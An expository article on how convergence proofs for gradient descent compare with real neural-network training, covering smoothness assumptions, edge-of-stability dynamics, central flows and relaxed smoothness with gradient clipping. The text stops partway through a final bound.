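# The theory-practice gap in deep learning: what convergence proofs assume and how real training departs from it

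## What a convergence proof assumes and what it delivers

A convergence proof is a mathematical argument that a training algorithm, run for long enough, will bring a model's adjustable numbers, called weights, to values with some desirable property. Deep learning trains neural networks, which are models made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers find the settings of their training algorithms mostly by trial and error, while mathematicians prove theorems about the same algorithms or similar ones. The theory-practice gap is the mismatch between these theorems and actual training. Real networks often violate the theorems' conditions, and the theorems whose conditions they do meet tend to have modest conclusions.

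Schmidt (2026), in *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, recalls thinking in 2015 that theory and practice were coming together, because training methods with good proofs were also getting the best results. Then neural networks took over the field, and the method that worked best on them, Adam, had a faulty proof.

### Loss, gradient and step size

The training loss f(w) is the network's average error on its training data when its weights are w. If the network had a single weight, f would be a curve and its derivative would give the slope. With a million weights, w is a point in a million-dimensional space, and the gradient ∇f(w) replaces the derivative and lists the slope along each weight. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, and its length, ‖∇f(w)‖, measures how steep the loss is at w.

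Gradient descent (GD) repeatedly moves the weights against the gradient:

w ← w − η∇f(w)

η is the step size, which practitioners call the learning rate. Computing ∇f(w) exactly takes a pass through all the training data, so in practice people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes the same update but estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. With a billion examples, a step that uses one example takes a billionth of the computation of a full step.

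A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, so GD stops if it reaches one. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. A zero gradient guarantees a low value only for special functions. The best known are convex functions, whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every stationary point of a convex function is a lowest point, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

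Proofs about GD also need some control over curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For a single weight that is the second derivative. For many weights the second derivatives fill a matrix, the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. This number, taken at the current weights, is the sharpness. Smoothness is the assumption that one fixed L works everywhere in the inequality

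‖∇f(w) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖ for all w and v,

so that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. For a loss with second derivatives this puts a ceiling of L on the curvature at every point of the space, including points that training never visits.

### The descent lemma

The standard argument, which Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, sets out in full, needs little more than school calculus. Move from w to v in a straight line. After a fraction s of the trip the distance covered is s‖v − w‖, so by smoothness the gradient has changed by at most L·s‖v − w‖. The loss therefore climbs faster than the starting slope predicts by at most L·s‖v − w‖² per unit of s. Integrating s from 0 to 1 gives one half, and the result is the descent lemma:

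f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖²

Now let v be the point that GD moves to, w⁺ = w − η∇f(w). Substituting gives

f(w⁺) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(w)‖²

When η is below 2/L, the bracket is positive and the step lowers the loss unless the gradient is already zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/L, where it equals ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L).

The limit 2/L is easy to see on the one-weight loss f(w) = Lw²/2. Its gradient is Lw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηL. At η = 1.9/L the factor is −0.9, so w switches sides of the minimum at each step but gets closer to it. At η = 2/L it jumps between the same two points forever, and at 2.1/L the jumps grow.

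Now add up T steps taken with η = 1/L. Each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L), and the total drop cannot exceed f(w0) − f*, where w0 is the starting point and f* is the lowest value the loss can take. The squared gradient norms along the way therefore sum to at most 2L(f(w0) − f*). The smallest of T numbers is no larger than their average, so

smallest ‖∇f(w)‖² seen in T steps ≤ 2L(f(w0) − f*)/T

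With L = 1,000, a loss gap f(w0) − f* of 10 and a target gradient norm of 0.1, the bound is 2 × 1,000 × 10 / 0.1² = 2 million steps, each of them a pass through the whole dataset. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that for any method, including methods that use higher derivatives, some smooth function requires this many steps up to a constant factor.

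### A small gradient is not a low loss

The bound limits the gradient, but the loss can still be high where the gradient is small. In the example above, a slope of 0.1 sustained over a distance of 100 lowers the loss by 10, which is the entire loss gap. A large network can easily move that far, since changing each of a million weights by 0.1 covers a distance of 100. GD could therefore meet its target on a long, gentle slope with the loss barely reduced.

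The bound also doesn't imply that the weights converge. Sun (2020), in the survey *Optimization for deep learning*, points out that the usual textbook statement, "every limit point is a stationary point", allows a run to have several limit points, or to have none because the weights diverge to infinity. With no limit points the statement is vacuously true, which Sun compares to the claim that every dragon on earth is green.

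Weissmann cites a theorem that GD with small constant steps and a random start has probability zero of converging to any saddle that has a direction of downward curvature. But the theorem does not limit how long GD can stay near such a saddle, or rule out convergence to a poor local minimum.

### Adding noise

For SGD the usual extra assumption is bounded variance. The batch gradient g must be right on average, so that its expected value is ∇f(w), and its expected squared error must never exceed a fixed number σ²:

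E‖g − ∇f(w)‖² ≤ σ² at every w

Putting g into the descent lemma and averaging over the random batch gives

E f(w⁺) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(w)‖² + η²Lσ²/2

The last term comes from noise in the gradient samples. It stays the same size while the gradient shrinks, so with a fixed step size SGD makes steady progress at first, then moves erratically once the noise term rivals the gain. A smaller η reduces the noise term but slows progress. If σ = 1 in the example, summing the inequality as before and choosing η to limit the noise term gives a step size of 0.000005 and 800 million steps. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) proved that under these assumptions every algorithm needs on the order of (f(w0) − f*)Lσ²/ε⁴ gradient samples in the worst case, where ε is the target gradient norm. SGD attains that order, so no algorithm can improve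 on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

Interpolation is the assumption that some weights fit every training example perfectly. Gradient noise is zero at those weights, so SGD can converge with a constant step size. Schmidt notes that the assumption holds for some computer-vision models but fails for language models, because a sentence rarely has only one correct next word.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

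Ideally, a proof would show that training reaches the lowest loss, but no method can guarantee that for an arbitrary function with a reasonable amount of computation. Suppose f is flat except for one narrow pit. An algorithm that only evaluates f at chosen points can't detect the pit until it tests a point inside. To be sure of finding it, the algorithm has to search a grid over the whole space, and the number of grid points multiplies with each added weight. The textbook chapter *Nonlinear Optimization* gives a worst-case lower bound on the order of 1/ε^d function evaluations for d weights and accuracy ε. With 10 weights and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 10 billion evaluations, and networks have millions or billions of weights. Well-behaved derivatives lower the exponent, but the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with d. Arjevani and colleagues note that even checking whether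 a given point is a local minimum is intractable in general.

A theorist must therefore settle for a weaker goal, such as a small gradient, or assume something that rules such landscapes out. Stronger assumptions give stronger or faster guarantees. Suppose the loss in the running example also satisfied the PL inequality, under which the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss f(w) − f*, with μ = 1. Then GD would cut the loss gap from 10 to 0.01 in about 7,000 steps. This guarantee covers the loss itself, and it takes far fewer steps than the 2 million needed to guarantee a small gradient under smoothness alone.

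| Assumption | What it requires | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (and smooth) | The loss is bowl-shaped | GD approaches the lowest loss; the gap shrinks like 1/T |
| Smooth | One L caps the curvature everywhere | GD finds a small gradient at some step; nothing about the loss level |
| Relaxed smooth | Sharpness is at most L0 + L1‖∇f(w)‖ | A small gradient without a global L, if the algorithm shortens its steps where the gradient is large |
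| PL (and smooth) | Squared gradient at least proportional to excess loss | GD reaches the lowest loss; the gap shrinks by a fixed factor each step |
| Very wide | So many units per layer that the weights barely move | GD drives the training loss to its minimum; features learned in training stay out of the picture |
| Merely piecewise well-behaved | Smooth pieces joined at kinks | SGD with shrinking steps and bounded weights approaches points that are stationary in a generalised sense; no rate |

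The row for very wide networks relies on the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that governs training when the weights hardly change. Of the assumptions that start from an actual network, this one leads to the most attractive conclusion, but Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a theorem may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning.

### Idealising the loss, the algorithm or the network

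Smoothness is an idealisation that fails even for the smallest possible deep network, which multiplies its input by one weight a and then by another weight b. With a single training example whose input and target are both 1, the loss is f = (ab − 1)²/2. Its second derivative with respect to a is b², which has no upper limit, so no single L works everywhere. Sun and Schmidt both state the same conclusion for neural networks in general. Sun notes that assuming the weights stay within a bounded region restores a finite L, but the L for that region may be huge, which makes 1/L tiny.

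Other proofs idealise the algorithm. The theorem may cover GD when engineers run SGD, or assume that SGD draws each example independently when real code shuffles the dataset and goes through it in order. It may also require a step-size schedule that practitioners avoid because it trains badly. Theorists can also idealise the network, by letting its width go to infinity or by removing the nonlinear operations between its layers. A single proof often makes more than one of these idealisations, and idealising the network can give the loss a convenient property. For example, the loss of a very wide network satisfies a form of the PL inequality near the starting point.

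### False assumptions and weak conclusions

If a network violates a theorem's assumption, the theorem doesn't apply to it, though the conclusion may still hold for some other reason. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, break a typical proof into steps. The theorist picks a measure of success, such as the excess loss, bounds it by an algebraic expression, and shows that the algorithm keeps that expression small. The assumption serves only to justify these inequalities, which can hold without it, so Tran and colleagues measure them directly during training.

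False assumptions also cause practical problems, because theorists derive recommended settings from them. According to *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026), earlier analyses of Muon and Scion, two recent optimizers that treat each layer's weight matrix as a unit, all assume that L is the same for every layer. The recommended step sizes are therefore tiny, constant and identical for every layer, very different from the tuned values that work best.

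A theorem can also be true of real networks and explain very little. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) argues that classical non-convex theory has this problem, because convergence to a stationary point does not explain the consistently low training losses that SGD reaches. Training may not even end at a stationary point. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, tracked network weights during training and found that they were still making large movements through flat regions when the loss appeared to have converged.

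A subtler weakness is that the bound is pessimistic. The figure of 2 million steps is a worst case over all smooth functions, and the functions that attain it are artificial. Carmon and colleagues build theirs like a chain, so that each query reveals at most one new relevant coordinate, and nobody trains a network with that loss. The thesis *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) traces part of the problem to structure particular to neural networks, which usually affects how an optimizer behaves and which classical theory does not fully capture.

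Schmidt adds that the descent lemma is loose even on simple problems, because it uses the largest curvature anywhere, assumes that the gradient points in the sharpest direction, and treats each step in isolation. The curvature at the current weights may be far smaller, and the gradient may point in a flatter direction. In one of Schmidt's demonstrations on a quadratic loss, GD takes 24 steps at 2.1/L, above the supposed limit, and appears to diverge. A single step at 1/L then brings it closer to the solution than 25 steps at 1/L would have. The large steps make fast progress along the flat direction while the error in the steep direction grows, and the last step removes that error. Something related happens in real networks at the edge of stability. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) describes how the loss keeps falling over the long run at step sizes too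 large for GD to settle at nearby stationary points.

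## Small steps and fixed curvature: gradient descent at the edge of stability

The descent lemma guarantees progress only when η is below 2/L, and on a quadratic loss that limit is exact, as the one-weight example showed. With several weights, the factor 1 − ηL applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with L replaced by the curvature in that direction. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quadratic with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the error by −0.8 in the sharp direction and by 0.91 in the flat one, so GD converges. At η = 0.11, the error in the flat direction shrinks slightly faster, by a factor of 0.89 per step, but the sharp direction's factor is −1.2, so GD diverges.

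A quadratic approximates a network's loss near any given point, with the sharpness at that point, S(w), taking the place of L. Cohen and colleagues measured S(w) and found that it usually doesn't stay below 2/η throughout successful GD training, contrary to what the approximation suggests.

### The experiments

The researchers trained networks with plain GD instead of SGD, which rules out random batches as the cause of any unusual behaviour. The basic experiment used a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units each and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They plotted the training loss and the sharpness over the run, with a horizontal line at 2/η.

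At the small step size of 2/600, the sharpness climbed for nearly the whole run and never reached 600. Cohen and colleagues call this climb progressive sharpening. At η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time. For about 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss, and then the loss spiked. On a quadratic, the loss would have kept growing without bound, but here it came back down. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss rose and fell over short stretches while declining over long ones, and the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above.

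Another run used η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only when it reached the new threshold of 300. So it had levelled off because of the step size, not because the network had run out of sharper regions to move into.

The pattern held for eleven small networks with different layers and nonlinearities, trained with both squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It also held for a Transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained on Wikipedia text and for three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

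Smaller steps would keep the theory valid but make training much slower. Cohen and colleagues simulated training one of the image networks, a VGG, with infinitesimally small steps, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A step size that is safe throughout must therefore be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps. The threshold for that step size is only 2/0.16 = 12.5, so the fast run passed through much flatter regions than the slow one would.

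The textbook alternative is to set the step size at each step to 1/S(w), where S(w) is the current sharpness. This guarantees that the loss falls every time. In one test, this rule did clearly worse than a fixed step size of one over the initial sharpness, even though the fixed step often raised the loss.

These results are a bigger problem for the theory than the lack of a global L. Even a smoothness proof that assumes bounded curvature only along the training path doesn't apply at the edge of stability, because the curvature there sits just above the largest value the proof allows. After a moderate cut in η, the curvature climbs to the new limit. Relaxed smoothness, the subject of the next section, doesn't solve the problem in its original form either, because its GD guarantee implies that the loss falls at every step, which isn't true at the edge of stability.

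Wide or shallow networks, and networks trained on easy datasets, sharpen much less than others, so a step size small enough to stay below the edge may be practical for them. Under cross-entropy the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because the loss flattens out once the network classifies most examples with confidence. Under SGD the sharpness doesn't settle at any fixed value. Cohen and colleagues left open why networks sharpen and why GD doesn't diverge once they have.

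### Why training does not blow up

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) answers the second question with a third-order term in the expansion of the loss, which keeps training from diverging. The usual analysis drops this term because the descent lemma approximates the loss only to second order.

We can track gradient descent at the edge of stability with two numbers. Let x be the distance of the weights from a reference point on the valley floor, measured along the sharpest direction, and let y be the sharpness minus 2/η. The process runs in a cycle.

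1. While x is tiny, GD moves downhill, and in neural networks downhill tends to be towards higher sharpness. If α = −∇f·∇S measures that overlap, y grows by about ηα per step.
2. Once y is positive, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy). At η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 201 the factor is −1.01, so the swings change sign every step and double in size in about 70 steps.
3. When x is large, the third-order term matters. Across the valley the loss is roughly S(w)x²/2, so at a point high on the valley wall the gradient also points towards larger S. The extra term is (x²/2)∇S, and GD steps against it. Because it depends on x², it has the same sign on both walls and doesn't cancel as x flips back and forth. The sharpness now changes by η(α − βx²/2) per step, where β = ‖∇S‖², and it falls once x² exceeds 2α/β.
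4. When the sharpness is back below 2/η, the factor multiplying x is smaller than 1 in size. The swings die down and sharpening starts again.

A loss with two weights, x and s, reproduces the cycle:

f(x, s) = sx²/2 − αs

The curvature in the x direction is s. Each GD step multiplies x by 1 − ηs and adds η(α − x²/2) to s, so these are the equations above with β = 1. When x is small, s rises slowly. Once s passes 2/η, |x| grows until x²/2 exceeds α, and then s falls. Damian and colleagues point out that, after a change of variables, the continuous version of these equations is the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. The oscillation corresponds to the predators and sharpness to the prey, because the oscillation grows when sharpness is high and then reduces it.

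Their theorem compares GD with an imaginary run. After each gradient step, the imaginary run moves to the nearest point in the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η and the slope along the sharpest direction is zero. The real run stays close to the imaginary one, with a loss higher by about x²/η. Since the imaginary run never leaves the stable region, a descent lemma applies to it and its loss falls at every step. The real loss declines in the long run because the imaginary run's loss does, and it spikes because of the x²/η term.

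The theorem assumes progressive sharpening rather than explaining it. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue of the Hessian has reached the threshold and that the third derivatives are well behaved. The guarantee covers only on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, too few to prove that training converges.

Damian and colleagues tested the predictions on a fully connected network and a convolutional one trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and on a two-layer Transformer trained on film-review sentences. The predicted loss, sharpness and distance between the two runs closely matched the measured values, and the two runs stayed close throughout training, longer than the theorem guarantees. In some other runs, especially with logistic loss, the condition on the fourth derivative failed and the predictions required an extended set of equations. If training continues, several eigenvalues normally reach the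 threshold, and Damian and colleagues found that the motion then becomes much more chaotic.

### Central flows: averaging out the oscillation

When several directions are unstable, their swings interact and predicting each one becomes infeasible. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) instead modelled the average path in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*.

The starting point is gradient flow, dw/dt = −η∇f(w), which is what GD becomes when its steps are infinitesimally small. GD follows gradient flow closely until the sharpness reaches 2/η and then takes a different route. To find that route, write the weights as an average position plus a swing of size x along the sharpest direction, and average the gradient over many swings. The second-order term is proportional to x and averages to zero. The third-order term is proportional to x² and survives. If σ² is the average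 of x², the averaged path obeys

dw/dt = −η[∇f(w) + (σ²/2)∇S(w)]

The value of σ² is still unknown, and the authors fix it with an observation: at the edge, the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the two forces on the sharpness cancel,

σ² = −2∇S·∇f / ‖∇S‖²

which is Damian and colleagues' 2α/β again. Substituting it removes from the gradient the component that would raise the sharpness. The path then slides along the boundary of the stable region. When several directions have reached the threshold, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and three similar conditions determine it uniquely.

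Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that the loss along a central flow never rises. The loss measured in training is higher by σ²/η, because the actual weights oscillate between the valley walls. The flow also separates two effects of the step size. A larger η moves the weights faster and confines them to a flatter region, so it changes where GD ends up as well as how quickly it gets there.

The researchers ran GD and its central flow from the same starting weights on three kinds of image network trained on part of CIFAR-10 and three kinds of sequence model trained on a synthetic sorting task. In one run, with an image Transformer at η = 0.01, the first eigenvalue reached the threshold around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600. GD stayed close to the central flow but kept moving further from gradient flow. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the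 swings in each unstable direction, even where the swings looked erratic.

The central flow is less accurate at larger step sizes, for networks with ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero, and often with cross-entropy rather than squared error. At very large step sizes real training sometimes diverges midway, which the central flow never does. The method covers only full-batch training without momentum, and simulating a flow takes so much computation that the tests used small networks. The derivation of the flow is informal, as the authors state, so the proof that the loss never rises applies only to the flow. The evidence that the flow describes GD is the measured match between them.

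Two papers from 2026 model the same regime in continuous time. *Edge Flow* keeps the loss spikes and the wobble in sharpness that central flows smooth out, and *Rod Flow* aims to track gradient descent once it has settled at the edge of stability.

### Proofs that allow large steps

A few theorems do prove convergence beyond the classical limit, for much simpler models than the networks above.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, study logistic regression, which classifies examples into two groups with a single layer of weights. They assume that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every training example on its correct side with a positive margin. They prove that GD then converges at any constant step size η, however large. The loss may jump around at first, for a number of steps of order η, but it then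 falls steadily, to about 1/(ηt) after t more steps.

The reason is that the logistic loss flattens as it approaches zero. With separable data, it has no minimum at finite weights and approaches zero as the weights grow. For examples of length at most 1, the sharpness is never more than the loss. Once the loss has fallen to 1/η, the sharpness is therefore at most 1/η, half the stability limit, and the theorem shows that GD stays stable from then on.

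It remains to show that GD gets that far. A standard convex proof tracks the squared distance from the weights to a fixed comparison point. Each step adds an overshoot term, η²‖∇f(w)‖², to the squared distance, and small-step proofs use smoothness to control it. Wu and colleagues instead move the comparison point further out along the separating direction, by η/(2γ). Every training example pushes the weights partly in that direction, so each step makes extra progress towards the new point, and this extra progress is always at least as large as the overshoot term.

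Large steps are also faster. With a budget of T steps and η proportional to T, the final loss is of order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. There is a dataset of two examples on which GD can do no better than order 1/T if its loss never rises, so the faster rate on that dataset requires instability at the start.

The constants in the theorem are large. With 1,000 examples, a margin of 0.1 and η = 1,000, the fast rate requires at least 12 million steps and guarantees a loss of about 0.00002. The classical limit for this problem is η = 8. Wu and colleagues suspect that the dependence on the number of examples is an artefact of their proof, and in their tests with digit images, larger steps reached lower losses sooner. A bigger limitation is that the sharpness in their setting falls towards zero as training proceeds, so the instability is temporary. In Cohen and colleagues' networks, the sharpness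 rises to the threshold and stays there, at least until late in training. The extension to two-layer networks assumes a network so wide that it behaves like a linear model, and the minimum width depends on the step size.

Other theorems do end at the threshold. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, built a simple function on which GD provably converges to a point with sharpness just under 2/η. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, generalised this to every loss of the form l(ab), where a and b are two weights multiplied together and l satisfies one condition at its minimum z*:

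3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ > 0

The marks denote derivatives. The condition holds if the curvature of l decreases away from the minimum on both sides, and it can also hold if l is strongly asymmetric.

The product makes convergence possible. Any pair with ab = z* is a minimum, and its sharpness is l″(z*)(a² + b²), so the minima form a curve along which the sharpness varies without limit. Suppose GD starts near a minimum that is slightly too sharp for its step size. The product ab soon settles into jumping between two values on either side of z*. Meanwhile a² + b² shrinks a little with every pair of jumps, and the weights drift along the curve towards flatter minima. When the sharpness dips below 2/η, the jumping dies out and GD converges. Gan's formula for the final sharpness is

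2/η − 3η·l″(z*)⁴ / (3(l‴)² − l″l⁗)

plus smaller terms, with all derivatives taken at z*.

The condition covers binary cross-entropy if the labels are soft. A hard label of 1 puts the minimum at infinity, but a label of 0.9 makes it finite. The gap below 2/η is then about 0.017η. Squared error is excluded because its third and fourth derivatives are zero, so the theorem does not cover the smallest deep network from the previous section, with loss (ab − 1)²/2. Other work proves that GD converges on that loss with large steps, but it ends with a sharpness well below 2/η, unlike in real networks. Multiplying more weights together restores the condition, which suggests that depth contributes to the effect.

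The guarantee covers only a model with two weights, and GD must start close to a minimum and only slightly above the threshold, with a sufficiently small η. For a real network, Gan could only compute an analogous quantity for many weights while training a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes. This quantity was large and positive while the sharpness oscillated around the threshold, which is consistent with the theory, but no theorem connects it to convergence in such a network.

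### Where the threshold comes from

Self-stabilization explains why sharpness stays near 2/η once it is there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, set out to show why GD must go there from any starting point. The argument begins by turning the descent lemma into an equation. Let d be a GD step and r the curvature along it, a weighted average over the segment between the old and the new weights. For any loss with continuous second derivatives,

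f(w + d) − f(w) = −(‖d‖²/2)(2/η − r)

The loss falls when r is below 2/η and rises when it is above. Summing over a run gives

average of r = 2/η − 2 × (total drop in loss)/E

where E is the sum of all squared step lengths, and the average gives longer steps more weight. The loss can only drop by so much. If E keeps growing, the average curvature has to approach 2/η. In Litman's experiments, with four step sizes and 4,000 steps each, it did.

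The average curvature depends heavily on E. Let η = 0.01, so that the threshold is 200, and let the loss drop by 2 in total. The equation then gives an average curvature of 196 if E is 1, but 0 if E is 0.02, which is far from the edge. A run that descends smoothly takes ever shorter steps, so its E stays small, and Cohen and colleagues' run at η = 2/600 reached 99% accuracy without its sharpness reaching the threshold. The back-and-forth motion at the edge makes E large. The equation thus shows that a run that keeps taking long steps without diverging must have a curvature near 2/η along them. It does not show that a given network will take such steps, so "forced" is too strong a word for what happens from an arbitrary start. Litman acknowledges that the theorems do not predict how long a run stays near the threshold or how the loss falls there.

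### Random batches and other optimizers

Practical training uses random batches, which make the sharpness level off below 2/η, and further below for smaller batches. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this gap by adding noise to the self-stabilization cycle. Noise keeps the weights swinging across the valley when the swings would otherwise die out, and bigger swings push the sharpness down harder.

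The sharpness stops changing when the average of x² equals 2α/β, as before. The size of the swings stops changing when the shrinkage per step matches the noise added per step:

average x² = (1 + ηy)² × average x² + η²σᵤ²

where σᵤ² is now the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. The noise term is positive, so the factor (1 + ηy)² has to be below 1, which makes y negative. Solving for small y gives

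sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσᵤ²/(4α)

Halving the batch size roughly doubles the noise variance and therefore the gap. With the full dataset, the noise vanishes and the GD result returns. Liao and colleagues report quantitative agreement on several kinds of CIFAR-10 network. Their theorem still assumes a single unstable direction and also requires the total gradient noise to be small. That requirement is hard to reconcile with small batches, where the gap is most visible. Andreyev and Beneventano identified a different quantity that does reach 2/η under SGD. They named it batch sharpness, and it is the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient.

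The stability threshold depends on the optimizer. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one. On a quadratic with β = 0.9, the standard form raises the threshold from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η = 3.8/η, while Nesterov's variant lowers it to about 1.4/η. Cohen and colleagues saw the sharpness in real networks rise to these modified thresholds and stop there.

RMSProp, a close relative of the popular optimizer Adam, gives each weight its own step size based on recent gradients. The relevant sharpness is the largest curvature after rescaling each direction by its step size, and it settles around 2. Cohen, Damian and colleagues also derived a central flow for RMSProp, though it is somewhat less accurate than the one for GD. When they removed the flow's tendency to avoid high curvature, it moved into sharper regions, its steps shrank and the loss fell more slowly. So in RMSProp,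 the instability that classical step-size limits are meant to prevent helps keep training fast.

These formulas are still off by an amount that depends on the optimizer. *The Road Taken* (2026) trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with several full-batch methods, including Adam, and found systematic offsets from the expected threshold. A new threshold, based on the curvature in the direction the optimizer moves and on how well that direction lines up with the gradient, removes most of these offsets. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) instead keeps the ordinary sharpness and adds a correction for how the optimizer filters past gradients. Researchers have not yet agreed on one definition of the edge that fits every optimizer.

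### The distance to real networks

The theorems whose conditions can be checked before training concern a linear classifier or a product of a few weights. Results for realistic networks assume something about the training run, usually that the sharpness tends to keep increasing. Damian and colleagues measured their conditions in the networks they trained, so their assumptions have some empirical support.

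The descent lemma gave a number of steps after which a network is sure to have reached some target, but none of this work does. A central flow's loss never rises, but it might fall very slowly. Cohen, Damian and colleagues prove that at any point the flow lowers the loss no faster than gradient flow would, because it drops part of the gradient to keep the sharpness down. A plausible explanation for the VGG network's fiftyfold saving is that GD is constrained in only a few directions at the edge and can take long steps in all the others. But no theorem predicts 329 steps, or anything close to it.

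Dataset size is probably a smaller obstacle than the missing guarantee. Researchers have observed the edge of stability on large image and translation datasets and noticed no differences from small ones, although computing a central flow at that scale has so far required too much computation. The usual combination of small batches, Adam, cross-entropy and a scheduled step size is a bigger problem than size, because each takes training outside the setting where the theory is most accurate.

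Progressive sharpening remains the largest gap. It has been proved for some two-layer models but only observed in standard networks. Until it can be derived from the architecture and the data, the only way to learn whether a given step size will bring a network to the edge of stability is to train the network and measure the sharpness. For the VGG network, finding the peak of 2,227.6 required simulating the entire small-step run, which the large step size was meant to avoid.

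## Letting curvature grow with the gradient: relaxed smoothness

The function f(x) = x⁴ has a single minimum, but its second derivative, 12x², has no upper limit, so no single L works for the whole line. The curvature is 1,200 at x = 10 and 0.12 at x = 0.1, so the safe step size at x = 10 is 10,000 times smaller than at x = 0.1. A GD run that starts at x = 10 with η = 1/1,200 takes about 15,000 steps to reach 0.1, all but about 150 of them after x falls below 1.

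Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, proposed a ceiling on curvature that rises where the loss is steep. A loss satisfies relaxed smoothness, or (L0, L1)-smoothness, if

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L0 + L1‖∇f(w)‖ at every w

The left side is the size of the largest curvature in any direction, upward or downward. Setting L1 = 0 gives back ordinary smoothness.

For x⁴ the gradient has size 4|x|³, so with L1 = 3 the bound on the curvature is L0 + 12|x|³. The curvature 12x² exceeds 12|x|³ only when |x| is below 1, and by at most 16/9, at |x| = 2/3. The bound therefore holds for all x with L0 = 16/9. Zhang and colleagues prove that every polynomial in one variable of degree three or more has such a pair of constants, although none of these polynomials has a global L.

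### The measurements behind the bound

Zhang and colleagues based the condition on experiments. They trained AWD-LSTM, a three-layer recurrent language model, on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection with 887,000 training words. Every five steps during the first pass through the data, they recorded the length of the gradient and an estimate of the local curvature. They estimated the curvature by dividing the change in the gradient along the next step by the distance moved. The gradient length and the estimated curvature rose and fell together.

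ResNet20, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, showed no such correlation under its default settings. The correlation appeared when the researchers clipped the gradients and raised the learning rate to 5. They suggest that clipping lets training cross sharply curved regions without diverging, whereas unclipped training needs a small step size and has to stay where the curvature varies little. If so, the correlation depends on the training algorithm as well as on the loss. The estimate also covers curvature only along the training steps, while the definition limits curvature in every direction.

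### How clipping restores progress

When ‖∇f(w)‖ exceeds a threshold, gradient clipping shrinks the gradient to that length and keeps its direction. Engineers adopted clipping to deal with exploding gradients in recurrent networks, and the theory came later. Zhang (2022), who also led the clipping paper, describes this order as typical in the thesis *Optimization Theory and Machine Learning Practice*, observing that theoretical analysis hardly ever yields faster algorithms than practitioners have already found.

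To see why clipping fits the new assumption, write C(w) = L0 + L1‖∇f(w)‖ for the ceiling at w. The descent lemma needs a limit on curvature along the whole step, and the gradient may grow on the way and raise the ceiling. But it can only grow so fast. Moving a tiny distance s changes the gradient by at most C·s, and therefore changes C by at most L1·C·s. The ceiling grows no faster than a bank balance with compound interest at rate L1 per unit of distance, so over a distance of 1/L1 it rises at most by a factor of e ≈ 2.72. For any step no longer than 1/L1, the descent lemma thus holds with eC(w) in place of L:

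f(w⁺) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − η·eC(w)/2)‖∇f(w)‖²

Choosing η = 1/(eC(w)) guarantees that f decreases by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2eC(w)). The step has length ‖∇f(w)‖/(eC(w)), which is always below 1/L1, as the argument requires.

Where the gradient is small, L0 dominates the curvature bound and η is nearly constant. Where the gradient is large, the L1 term dominates, so η shrinks in proportion to 1/‖∇f(w)‖ and every step has nearly the same length, 1/(eL1). Clipped GD behaves almost the same way, with a fixed step size for short gradients and a fixed step length for long ones. On x⁴, GD with this η takes about 140 steps to go from 10 to 0.1, compared with 15,000 for GD with a fixed step size.

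Zhang and colleagues' proof follows the same route with other constants. Their theorem sets η = 1/(10L0) and limits the length of each step to 1/(10L1), or to 1 if that is smaller. Clipped GD then finds a gradient no longer than ε within

20L0(f(w0) − f*)/ε² + 20·max(1, L1²)(f(w0) − f*)/L0

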